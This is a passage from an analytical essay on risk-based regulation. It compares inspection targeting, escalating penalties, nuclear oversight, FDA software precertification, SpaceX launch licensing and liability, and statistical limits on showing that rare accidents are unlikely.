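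The effect may be smaller than 9%. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance. Assignment to inspection reduced injuries by 3% over four years, with a 7% probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance if inspections did nothing. Part of the gap between 3% and 9% arises because many workplaces that were not assigned an inspection received one anyway. According to the online appendix by Johnson and colleagues, inspectors had visited 78% of the assigned workplaces by the end of the fourth year after the lottery year, but also 28% of the others. The lottery therefore raised the chance of a visit by only about 50 percentage points, so the effect of an actual visit should be about twice the effect of assignment. That would be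 6%, still short of 9%. Inspections of dangerous workplaces probably do reduce injuries, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

Johnson and colleagues then asked what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections and a better inspection list. The agency had been relying on a single year of old injury data. The 2008 list, for example, used injuries from 2006.

| How OSHA could have chosen workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
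|---|---|
| Highest injury rates over four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

Most of the gain comes from using a longer record. Injury rates fluctuate from year to year, as Conversable Economist explains, so a firm with one bad year in twenty can top the list just after it has fixed the problem. Four bad years in a row are much more likely to mean that something is wrong at the firm.

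This is good evidence for sending inspectors to firms with bad records, but it provides very little evidence about leaving good firms alone, because the experiment did not include workplaces with low injury rates. OSHA put a few of them on its lists each year to check whether their reports were accurate, but the economists removed these from the sample.

A low injury rate can be an unreliable basis for lighter review. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) describes two mistakes that OSHA makes when it targets firms by injury rate alone. It visits many firms that turn out to be fully compliant, and it misses dangerous firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately or because their hazards have not yet hurt anyone badly. Lighter review for firms with low rates would also give them a new reason to underreport injuries.

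### Raising the price for repeat offenders

Regulators can also set penalties according to an operator's record. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labels some offenders "high priority violators", then inspects them more often and fines them more heavily until they fix the problem.

The working-paper version of a study by the economists Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer follows one Texas oil refinery. In 2011 a pipeline there leaked benzene after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the refinery got the label. The next year it had a small release much like earlier ones, but the fine was twice as large. The refinery lost the label in 2013, after it had invested in cutting its pollution and substantially upgraded its emissions monitoring.

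An example with invented figures shows why escalating fines might work better than a flat fine. Suppose a plant could stop its violations for $300,000. If the regulator fines it $20,000 every year, the fines cost the plant about $200,000 in present value at a 10% interest rate, so it pays them and keeps polluting. If the regulator instead charges repeat offenders $40,000 a year until they make the repair, the present value of the fines rises to $400,000. The plant then makes the repair to avoid most of those fines, so the regulator collects very little.

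Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this matters. They used seven years of records on plants in heavily polluting industries, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations, to model how each plant weighs the cost of new equipment against future fines, inspections and the label itself. Their working paper put the average cost of the label to a plant at the equivalent of a $10,900 fine every quarter, on top of any actual fines.

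They then simulated enforcement without escalation, with the same fines for every violator. With total fines unchanged, pollution damage rose by 164%. Regulators would have had to raise fines by 519% to keep damage from rising. According to the working paper, making the existing escalation steeper would have changed little.

These figures are model predictions. The EPA never tested removing escalation, so they depend on plants weighing future costs roughly as the economists assumed. But the mechanism is plausible, and the estimated effect is large enough to remain substantial even if the model is quite inaccurate. Escalation also works without exempting anyone. Plants that obeyed the law could still expect regular inspections, and repeat offenders that cleaned up were rewarded with a return to that normal level of scrutiny.

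### Nuclear plants: a minimum for everyone

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) built both a minimum level of review and a way to increase it into the Reactor Oversight Process, adopted in 2000. According to the NRC's *ROP Framework*, every reactor, even one with a good record, gets the full baseline programme of inspections, carried out by inspectors stationed at the plant and others from regional offices. The NRC calls this the minimum effort needed to ensure that plants meet its safety objectives.

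Plant owners also report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns. The NRC gives a colour to each indicator and to each problem that inspectors find. For reactor safety problems, the colour usually depends on how much the problem raises the yearly chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to break down.

| Colour | Added yearly chance of core damage from a problem inspectors find | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of running |
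|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in a million | Up to 3 |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | More than 3 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | More than 6 |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | More than 25 |

The NRC based the boundary between green and white indicators mainly on past performance and the higher boundaries mostly on risk. It set the green-white boundary at a level that 95% of reactors had historically done better than, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* explains. A white indicator therefore means that a plant is doing worse than nearly all its peers used to, which is a reason to look more closely, though perhaps not to worry.

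The colours feed into the NRC's action matrix, a table with five columns. A plant with only green results sits in Column 1 and gets only the baseline inspection. One white result moves it to Column 2, one yellow to Column 3, and one red to Column 4, with more inspection at each step and more senior officials in charge from Column 4. The NRC does not allow a plant in Column 5 to operate. In 2016 Salem 2, a reactor in New Jersey, had too many unplanned shutdowns, and the NRC's *Action Matrix Summary* shows it in Column 2 with a supplemental inspection. Salem 1, at the same plant, stayed in Column 1. The NRC rates each reactor on its own record, so results at a company's other plants don't affect it.

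The design also responds to an old industry complaint that punishment was unpredictable. Under the previous system, the NRC often fined owners long after a violation, and for much less than the repair cost. It now keeps fines mainly for offences such as misreporting information or punishing workers who raise safety concerns. For other violations it uses extra inspections and formal orders, so owners can predict what a white result will lead to.

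The matrix can only react to what indicators and inspectors detect, and at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio they missed a hole in the reactor's lid until 2002. Baseline inspections are meant to limit that danger by covering areas that the indicators don't and checking that the owners' numbers are accurate.

Recent changes to the baseline therefore matter. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to overhaul its regulations and to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce unnecessary burdens. By September 2026 the agency had "rebaselined" the process, according to a letter to its chairman published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The letter supported efficient, risk-informed regulation, but questioned whether the NRC had properly evaluated the combined effect of changes that span 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. It gave the agency 15 days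 to justify each change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that, a week before the letter, the NRC had proposed a further overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, covering existing plants as well as new applicants.

People who favour relief for good performers should be wary of a lower inspection baseline. It gives every plant the same relief, whatever its record, and cuts back the inspections used to tell good plants from bad ones.

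### Certifying the firm instead of the product

The FDA went further in July 2017, when it began a pilot called Pre-Cert (short for precertification) to test whether it could approve software developers instead of reviewing each of their medical products in full. The case for this was strong on paper because developers update medical software constantly, and the agency's law dates from 1976, when a device was usually a physical object that stayed the same for years.

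More than 100 companies expressed interest, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA said when it announced them that one criterion was a demonstrated record of quality. It stopped at nine because a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the same information from ten or more parties.

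FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* lists the plan's four steps. The FDA would first appraise the company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence". It would then decide whether a product needed review before sale, carry out a shortened review if so, and monitor how the product performed in use.

For the appraisals, FDA staff met a company's engineers, security staff, clinical experts and others, and asked which measurements the company used to manage its software. The FDA staff collected 250 measurements and sorted them into nine groups, including complaints, defects and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and restoring the old version). They learned more from measurements kept up over time than from written procedures. A company at the lowest level of maturity could show that it followed its own documented process, while one at the highest could point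 to occasions when its measurements had led it to make a device safer.

The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the agency could not run the scheme under existing law. The FDA could not require participants to provide extra information, and if it had approved a new type of device under special rules for the pilot, those rules would also have applied to every equivalent device from other companies. There were also practical problems. Few products were available to test, and the early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support decisions. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned early on that the agency lacked the legal power and felt vindicated.

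Even if Congress changed the law, the more important problem would remain. The FDA found that an appraisal of the company could not replace checks on clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these checks were especially valuable for new or higher-risk ones. It was not yet ready to name even a group of low-risk devices for which the appraisal would be enough. Good engineering practices carry over from one product to the next, but they don't show that a new product's medical claim is true, so each claim has to be tested. An app that detects heart trouble can have flawless code and still fail patients if the signal it looks for doesn't indicate heart trouble.

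The EPA had already tried rewarding whole facilities through its National Environmental Performance Track, which began in 2000. To join, a site needed an environmental management system and a record of complying with the law, and it had to promise measurable improvements beyond legal requirements. In return, members got public recognition, a low priority for routine inspections and some relief from paperwork. About 500 sites eventually belonged.

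In 2007 the EPA's inspector general sampled 30 of the programme's members and found that only two had met all their commitments. Some had worse records on compliance or toxic releases than was typical for their industries. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash compared members with similar sites that had not joined and found little sign that the members were cleaner. The clearer difference was that members were more interested in public recognition and in dealing with outsiders. The EPA closed the programme in 2009.

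The EPA's Performance Track was a weak test of rewarding good records, because sites volunteered for it and the agency then had trouble confirming that they deserved the rewards. But any similar scheme will face the same difficulty, because firms will apply if they want relief, whether or not they have earned it. To tell which have, the agency needs good measurements taken by someone other than the firm.

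### Adding scrutiny and taking it away

In these cases, the evidence for adding scrutiny after a bad record is better than the evidence for removing it after a good one. OSHA's lottery and the air-pollution study both concern firms with problems. Only Pre-Cert and Performance Track tried to reward good firms, and neither gave its agency a reliable way to identify them.

Inspectors visit firms labeled bad more often, so they soon find out if that label is a mistake. A mistaken good label can last for years because inspectors visit those firms less often. Suppose a site breaks some rule on one day in five, and a visiting inspector always notices. The site has about a 7% chance of a clean record for the year with monthly visits and a 41% chance with quarterly visits. Lighter review therefore improves the site's apparent record, which then looks like a reason to lighten review further.

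Extra inspection of a safe firm wastes some of its time and the inspector's, but too little inspection of a dangerous firm can hurt people who had no part in the decision. A firm's record may also show no sign of the risk of a rare disaster.

Hampton's supporters can fairly reply that, with a fixed budget, every extra visit to a bad firm means one fewer for another firm. But if violators are as few as they say, the other firms would lose few visits, and none would need to be exempted from inspection. If an agency that inspects 1,000 sites four times a year decided to visit the worst 50 twelve times, the other 950 would still get an average of nearly 3.6 visits each, a cut of about a tenth.

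A larger cut in review can make sense where the possible harm is small, as with the pet cemetery, or where the firm sends the regulator a steady flow of data that the regulator can verify, and neither condition depends much on the firm's reputation.

None of the schemes loosened the safety standard, so they support only narrow relief for operator B. If B uses the same process to test its flight software every time, the regulator could review that process once, check occasionally that B still follows it, and stop requiring the same paperwork before each of 400 flights. A new engine would still need its own review, and inspectors would return after a crash, even in a year when B's accident rate was lower than A's.

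## The case for letting operators learn by failing, and what prior review costs

Even with lighter paperwork, operator B would still need permission before flying a new engine. Some critics of licensing think this wait makes people less safe, because it prevents flights that would reveal the engine's faults. These critics would let B fly, fix what breaks and pay for any damage.

### Error as a source of safety

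The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave this idea its fullest defence in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire* recounts his contrast between trial and error and "trial without error", in which nobody may try something until they have shown that it will do no harm. But people mostly learn whether a thing is safe by using it, so a rule that demands proof first prevents them from getting that proof.

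Wildavsky called the attempt to prevent dangers before they do damage "anticipation", and the ability to cope with them afterwards "resilience". Anticipation requires a central authority to predict which dangers will arrive. If the prediction is wrong, money goes to guarding against dangers that never arrive, and less is left to deal with the ones that do.

Preventive rules can also do harm directly. In an example from Contemporary Thinkers, a government bans a very slightly toxic chemical that people have used for decades, and manufacturers replace it with one that nobody knows much about. Similarly, a rule that makes everyone use the safest known method stops anyone from finding a safer one.

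His most disputable argument is that richer people are healthier, so a rule that makes a country poorer causes deaths somewhere. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* gives the test he drew from this: a safety rule must save more people than it kills. If, to invent a figure, every $20 million drained from an economy eventually led to one extra death, a rule costing $1 billion a year would have to save more than 50 lives a year. The real figure is hard to estimate because rich people live longer partly because money buys better food and medical care, but illness also makes people poor, and it is hard to separate the two effects. If the figure were $100 million, the same rule would need to save only more than ten lives a year.

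Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually the better strategy. This concession is bigger than it sounds, because people can learn from an error only if they survive it and notice it. A rocket explosion over an empty sea meets both conditions. If a chemical causes cancer after twenty years, the link may go unnoticed. Engineers learn a great deal when a dam fails above a town, but the town would never have agreed to the harm.

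Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, similarly argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that the law should allow new technologies by default, unless somebody makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. His model was the internet, where anyone could start a website without a licence. But a failed website mostly hurts its owner, and an opponent of Starship could argue that the danger of debris over an airline route meets Thierer's standard for restricting a technology.

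Robert Zimmerman, a space writer, applies the idea to rockets in Mercatus Center's *Who Made You Boss of the Universe?* He argues that the FAA doesn't know enough about an experimental rocket to judge it and depends on SpaceX's own investigations anyway. He concludes that SpaceX should fly when it says it is ready, and that the FAA should only make sure no aircraft are in the way. He has a point about who knows more, and in Shavell's model the same point favours liability. But keeping aircraft out of the way is a big job. In January 2025 at least 11 planes were inside the debris zone. To decide beforehand how much sky to close, someone has to estimate how likely the rocket is to break up, and where, and the FAA needs staff who can check that estimate.

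In the same article Brian Weeden, of the Secure World Foundation, replies that space is different because the whole world shares the risk. Under international law the United States must authorise and supervise its companies' launches and is liable for any damage they do abroad, so it has its own reason to review them beforehand.

### SpaceX on testing and licences

In October 2023 William Gerstenmaier, a SpaceX vice president who had run NASA's human spaceflight programmes, presented the company's case to a Senate subcommittee. *Statement of William H. Gerstenmaier* (2023) describes a method in which engineers design quickly, build an early test vehicle, fly it and change whatever failed. His best evidence was the reusable booster. SpaceX began trying to land rocket stages in 2012, lost several, and first recovered a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015. By the time he testified, it had landed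 boosters 235 times and reflown them 207 times, which no company or government outside the United States had done.

This is strong evidence that failing early can work, but weaker evidence about Starship, because many of the Falcon landing attempts came after the booster had already launched a customer's satellite. SpaceX would have lost the booster anyway without the attempt, so a crash cost it almost nothing. The crash also happened at a place SpaceX had chosen. A Starship that breaks up on the way to space is moving fast and still has most of its route ahead of it.

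Gerstenmaier separated "programmatic risk", the chance that a test fails, from "public risk", the chance that it hurts outsiders. He argued that the company should be responsible for the first and the FAA should review only the second. American law largely follows this division. A 1984 statute lets the government regulate launches only as far as necessary to protect public health and safety, property, national security, foreign policy and treaty obligations. According to The Space Review's *Putting the SpaceX-FAA dispute in context*, SpaceX may blow up as many of its own vehicles as it likes. Operators can therefore already learn by failing, and the dispute is over which failures endanger the public and how long the FAA takes to determine that.

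Starship's first full flight, in April 2023, shows how a risk to the company can become a risk to the public. The engines dug a 25-foot crater under the launch mount, and the flight exposed faults in the automated system that destroys a rocket when it goes astray, as Aviation Week (2023) reported. Residents of nearby Port Isabel had broken windows, damaged cars and a coating of dust, according to Taft's *SpaceX's Starship Explosion Shows the Need for Robust Commercial Space Insurance*. Damage to a launch pad concerns the public once pieces of the pad leave the site. A fault in the destruct system also matters to people outside the company, even in a test meant only to teach engineers something, because that system keeps a failed test from becoming a public accident.

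The FAA required SpaceX to show that it had carried out 27 safety recommendations before flying again, according to The Space Review's *The launch industry strains launch licensing*. SpaceX said the rocket had been ready since mid-September, and it flew in November. Waiting for the licence therefore took about two of the seven months between the flights. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wrote in September that the FAA rarely caused significant delays: "Overwhelmingly, the responsibility is ours."

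The complaint about the FAA's capacity is better founded. The office that licenses launches had a budget below $38 million a year. Gerstenmaier said it could only review a company's applications one after another, so a firm with several programmes had to choose which to hold back. He also said the licence for Starship's first flight took nearly three years. New rules that took effect in 2021 were supposed to speed up licensing. Caryn Schenewerk, a consultant who used to work at SpaceX, told the senators that the FAA had issued four licences under them and had overrun its 180-day legal limit on at least two. Another company, Varda, had a capsule in orbit from June 2023 and was still waiting in October for permission to bring it down.

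Gerstenmaier asked Congress to at least double the licensing staff's resources, which would shorten the wait without loosening any safety rule. He also asked for "tiers of review based on operator and vehicle experience", which would favour SpaceX over almost everyone else. According to The Space Review, he said after the hearing that engineers could keep improving the rocket during a delay, but couldn't tell how much work to take on without knowing how long it would last.

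In September 2024, SpaceX said its fifth Starship had been ready since early August, but the FAA had moved its estimate for the licence from mid-September to late November. "The more we fly, the faster we learn," the company wrote (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). It said the paperwork for a launch now took longer than designing and building the rocket, and blamed "superfluous environmental analysis". According to The Space Review, this analysis covered the water system at the pad, the sonic boom of the returning booster and where a discarded ring between the two stages would fall.

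The FAA answered that SpaceX had changed the vehicle and the flight plan, and had reported in mid-August that the effects would reach a larger area. *SpaceX's Starship won't be licensed to fly again until late November* (2024) explains that this required the agency to consult others. An FAA official told a House hearing that SpaceX already got most of the office's resources because it did most of the flying. The agency completed its *Written Re-Evaluation of the 2022 PEA for Starship/Super Heavy* (2024) in October, and SpaceX flew on October 13, about ten weeks after it says it was ready and six weeks before the late-November date it had protested.

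A ten-week delay is a real setback for a firm that learns by flying. Whether the analysis was unnecessary depends on what counts as harm. Nobody thought the ring would kill anyone, but the people who would hear the boom had no say in the flight plan.

### Paying for the damage

If operators are to skip permission and pay for damage afterwards, someone has to make sure that they can pay. The U.S. Code already requires launch companies, which also need a licence, to buy insurance or show that they have the money to cover the "maximum probable loss" to third parties.

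The FAA works out that figure for each licence. FAA's *Financial Responsibility* warns that it is not the maximum possible loss. Analysts look for the worst accident with at least a one-in-ten-million chance and price each casualty at $3 million. If that accident would kill or seriously injure 40 people, the casualties would come to $120 million, and the company would need roughly that much cover plus an allowance for damaged property. The law caps the requirement at $500 million. An advisory committee whose report the FAA published has proposed counting only accidents with at least a one-in-a-million chance, which would leave out some of the worst ones and so lower the required cover.

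Under the rules in the eCFR, the federal government may cover successful claims that exceed the insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars (roughly $4 billion today), unless the company caused the damage by wilful misconduct. Payment is not automatic. According to the space-law blog Ground Based Space Matters, the President has to send Congress a compensation proposal, and policy and politics will probably decide the outcome.

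If an accident causes 1,000 casualties, or $3 billion of harm at the official price, the insurer pays $500 million and taxpayers pay the other $2.5 billion, subject to Congress's approval. The company's premium reflects at most a sixth of the loss. Shavell showed that a firm too poor to pay for a disaster takes too little care, and the indemnity puts a rich firm in the same position for any loss between the insured amount and the federal ceiling. Only the chance that Congress will refuse and the damage to the company's reputation give it a reason to take more care.

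For a launch that meets the FAA's limits, though, the expected harm to the general public is at most $300, which is 0.0001 expected casualties at $3 million each. If B flew 400 times a year at the limit, it would owe $120,000. The Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent agency, values a prevented death at more than $13 million when it judges road and air safety rules, but even at that value the charge would be far too small to change how anyone builds a rocket.

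The expected harm is small because the limit keeps it small, so it doesn't prove that the risk isn't worth two months of delay, though someone on Wildavsky's side could read it that way. Companies launch from the coast, over water, with a system for destroying stray rockets, partly because they can't get a licence otherwise. If payment replaced the licence, the expected harm would presumably grow, and it would matter a good deal that taxpayers stood behind most of it.

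Governments accept this arrangement because private insurers will cover only so much and foreign competitors have unlimited state backing, as *US Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (2025) explains. Britain also passed a law at the end of 2025 that limits what operators launching from its soil can owe for damage to third parties, according to the insurance broker Gallagher (2026). The policy of "iterate and pay in full" therefore has few real examples in spaceflight, where companies go through review first and pay only up to a limit afterwards.

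### What the wait costs makers of medical devices

There are too few rocket companies for anyone to measure how licensing affects innovation, but the FDA has decades of records on thousands of medical devices.

Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied American approvals of high-risk medical devices between 1977 and 2007. In the version she published in 2017, the first device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the next one. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that the delay uses up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, and costs more than 7% of the product's lifetime revenue. This seems to deter small firms from going first, as the share of financially constrained companies was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among those who followed.

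Stern found that the delay had little to do with how new the technology was. When the FDA published guidance on the evidence it wanted for a type of device, approval times fell by about 40%. Some of that drop may reflect the agency's growing experience, since it can only write guidance once it knows what to ask for. Still, a large part of the delay seems to come from firms not knowing what they have to prove. Gerstenmaier made a similar complaint, that the FAA was slow to give clear guidance on its new launch rules. A regulator can fix this by writing down its requirements, without relaxing any of them.

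Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studies what happens when the FDA lightens requirements by moving a whole type of device to a lower risk class. Rogers compared these types with similar ones that stayed in their class, before and after the change. Twelve types moved from class III, the strictest, to class II, and a larger group moved from class II to class I, where makers mostly don't need FDA permission.

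| | From class III to class II | From class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by 140% or more | Up 62%, though the result is not significant against his preferred comparison group |
| New firms entering | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm to patients | No consistent change, with signs of more hospitalisations | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

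The 600% increase started from a low base. A typical device type attracted one new firm per decade before the change and about seven per decade afterwards. That is still a large change in who gets to compete, and patents on the reclassified devices also drew more citations and had higher market value.

Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries to liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance protected makers of many class II devices from lawsuits, and they lost that defence when their products moved to class I. Larger companies, which can't escape a judgment by going bankrupt, improved their safety more than small ones did. A 2015 reclassification covered devices that had no such protection to lose, and their safety didn't change.

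If Rogers is right, this is the best evidence for letting firms go ahead and pay afterwards. But in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, the economist Matthew Fiedler pointed out that the FDA's injury database began to include hospitals' reports in 1991 and manufacturers' reports in 1996, around when many devices moved from class II to class I. If the flood of new reports affected reclassified devices differently from the others, a change in reporting could look like a change in safety. Rogers has since run further checks, such as counting serious injuries per procedure, and they support his finding. He also takes the 2015 result as a sign that reporting changes don't explain the fall in injuries. But that result fits Fiedler's explanation about as well, because the reporting rules were settled long before 2015. The fall in injuries is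 plausible, but a regulator shouldn't count on repeating it.

Fiedler also doubted that the results for class III would apply to other high-risk devices, because the FDA picked the ones it thought it could safely move. Rogers accepts this limit. His estimates suggest that moving a device type from class III to class II worsens the mix of injuries if it has been on the market for less than about 30 years, and improves it after that. For moves from class II to class I, the turning point is about 63 years. These ages are rough, and in one version of the calculation the trend behind the 63 years is too faint to distinguish from no trend. But the idea is sensible, because nobody knows early on how a device fails, and testing is how they find out.

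After some medical devices moved from class III to the less strict class II, the quarter of firms with the least experience of FDA review submitted about 850% more new devices, while the most experienced quarter submitted about 50% more. Established firms already know how to get through review. SpaceX's proposal to relax review for experienced operators would therefore apply where it would probably add the least innovation, and start-ups would still face full review. However, start-ups are also the least able to pay for an accident, so the firms that would innovate most under lighter review are also the least deterred by liability.

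### How much testing is enough

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) tried to find the best amount of testing for coronary stents, small tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open. Between 2004 and 2013, European regulators required makers to show that a stent was safe, while the FDA also required proof that it worked, usually from large clinical trials. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But makers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85% of those sold in the US, and the European trials were much smaller.

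The extra evidence was useful. While a stent already on sale in Europe was going through an American trial, European doctors' use of it rose and became steadier. Use of other stents showed neither pattern. Grennan and Town built a model of doctors' choices from monthly hospital purchases and used it to estimate the effect of requiring longer trials in Europe. The total benefit to patients and manufacturers was highest with 16 or 17 more months of testing, and the FDA's actual requirements were statistically indistinguishable from that optimum. Testing for that long would have raised the total benefit in Europe by 4% to 6%, or by less than half as much after accounting for what European doctors were already learning from American trials.

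This optimum depends heavily on the assumptions. The best amount of extra testing fell to zero when trials cost five times as much and firms dropped out if they couldn't recover the cost. It fell nearly to zero when new stents varied half as much in quality. A regulator who wanted to apply this to operator B would first have to ask how much each new version differs from the last.

The study also contains a warning for Wildavsky's side, that trial and error is worth allowing only if someone collects the data. Europe had, in effect, let doctors learn by doing, and Grennan and Town estimate that the doctors learned almost nothing that way. Doctors implanted the stents in large numbers, but no system linked each stent to what later happened to the patient. A rocket explosion is obvious and recorded by sensors, but a stent slightly worse than its rivals only causes a few more heart attacks among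 people who were already likely to have them. In the model, if use after approval had taught doctors as much as trials did, extra trials would have been unnecessary and the gain would have been 15% to 18%.

European regulators have since demanded more evidence, and are now criticised as too strict. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, review what followed the rules adopted in 2017. A manufacturer typically waits 19 to 22 months from application to certificate, and in surveys manufacturers report moving their first launches out of Europe. One economic model they discuss estimates that three extra years of patent-like protection for the riskiest devices would raise development aimed at Europe by 5.6% to 13.5%, which gives some idea of how much delay discourages it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules, and from February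 2027 each phase of an assessment will have a time limit. Much of this evidence comes from surveys of firms that would like less regulation, and Azamatov and colleagues found the evidence weakest on what has happened to patients.

### Inspections that don't stop work

Prior review makes a firm wait, unlike inspection of a factory that is already running. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. Inspected firms did no worse on sales, jobs, payroll, credit ratings or survival.

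The U.S. Department of Labor, in a review with the same title, rated this evidence "moderate". The economists knew which firms the state had drawn but not the list it had drawn from, so they built their own comparison group by matching industry, region and size. The later federal lottery showed a similar or smaller fall, depending on the method. With 818 firms, the study could also have missed a small loss of jobs. Still, the result weakens the claim that safety enforcement always reduces growth. Inspection seems to cost firms little, and the larger expense is waiting for approval.

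### Users, workers and bystanders

These studies of devices and workplaces all concern people who have some part in the activity. Patients agree to an implant, their doctor chooses it, and workers can at least ask for safer conditions or leave. In Grennan and Town's model, testing helps by giving doctors the information they need to avoid the worse stents. Someone under a flight path makes no such choice, so testing helps that person only if it leads to the flight being stopped or changed. None of these studies measured that benefit.

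The findings on costs apply to rockets much better than the findings on benefits. A firm that waits seven months loses seven months of sales no matter who is at risk, and the delay hurts small firms most. Anyone who applied these results directly to launch licensing would be too sceptical of review, because they would have a fair estimate of its costs but none of the harm it prevents.

Gene-edited and genetically modified crops come somewhat closer to imposing risks on others, since their pollen drifts into other people's fields. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* summarises research by Stuart Smyth and colleagues, which found that firms suspend further investment when decisions take more than six years. It also describes a study of new foods in which a wait of 12 to 18 months still left an average return of about 21%, within the range that companies aim for. Firms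 can evidently tolerate a wait of about a year if they expect it. Starship's first licence took nearly three years. The later waits of about two months were short by comparison, though they matter more to a company that wants to fly every few weeks than to one that sells seed once a year.

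## What a good record shows about rare disasters

A firm that flies every few weeks loses the most from waiting for permission. It also builds up a record faster than its competitors, and it would like regulators to accept that record in place of some of the waiting. Whether they should depends on how often the feared accident would happen. Regulators can learn a good deal from a few hundred flights about accidents that happen once in fifty flights, but almost nothing about those that happen once in a hundred thousand.

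### The rule of three

Suppose each event has the same chance *p* of an accident, and one event does not affect the next. The chance of *n* events in a row without an accident is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians stop believing in a value of *p* once it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so the highest value they still accept solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read that an operation has a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death can say with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below 3%.

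After 500 clean events, the upper limit on the accident rate is 0.6%. An operator whose true accident rate was 0.6% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through all 500 without an accident. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, an operator needs 30,000 clean events. The table applies this calculation to operators A and B, who carry out 10 and 400 events a year.

| Accident rate to demonstrate | Clean events needed | Time for A | Time for B |
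|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 years | 9 months |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 years | 7.5 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 years | 75 years |
| Below 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 | 15,000 years | 375 years |

B's volume is an advantage, since B can demonstrate in nine months what would take A thirty years. But the American limit is 0.0001 expected casualties per launch. If every accident hurt one person, that would mean one accident in 10,000 launches, and B would need 75 years to demonstrate a rate that low from its record alone.

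The Space Shuttle shows how far people can overread a clean record. By January 1986 it had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which by the rule of three was consistent with a loss rate as high as one flight in eight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger on the 25th flight, found that NASA's managers put the risk at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. The Shuttle then flew 87 times without a loss before Columbia broke up in 2003. In all, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. At that rate, the chance of 87 flights in a row without a loss is about 27%.

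### Software and driverless cars

The airliner standard of less than one catastrophic failure of each kind per billion flight hours is much harder to demonstrate. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that nobody can confirm such a figure for complex software before the aircraft have flown for a very long time. Yet the standard is not excessive. They cite an estimate that a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft may carry many such systems.

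Their calculation is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from an observer's belief about the failure rate and updates the belief as evidence comes in. If the observer starts with no opinion, and the software runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for a further *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. It would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of lasting a billion more, and 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would take about 114 years to accumulate them. The test does little to justify a more favourable opinion that an observer already holds. To believe after a 1,000-hour test that the software will probably last a million hours, the observer must have believed nearly as much beforehand.

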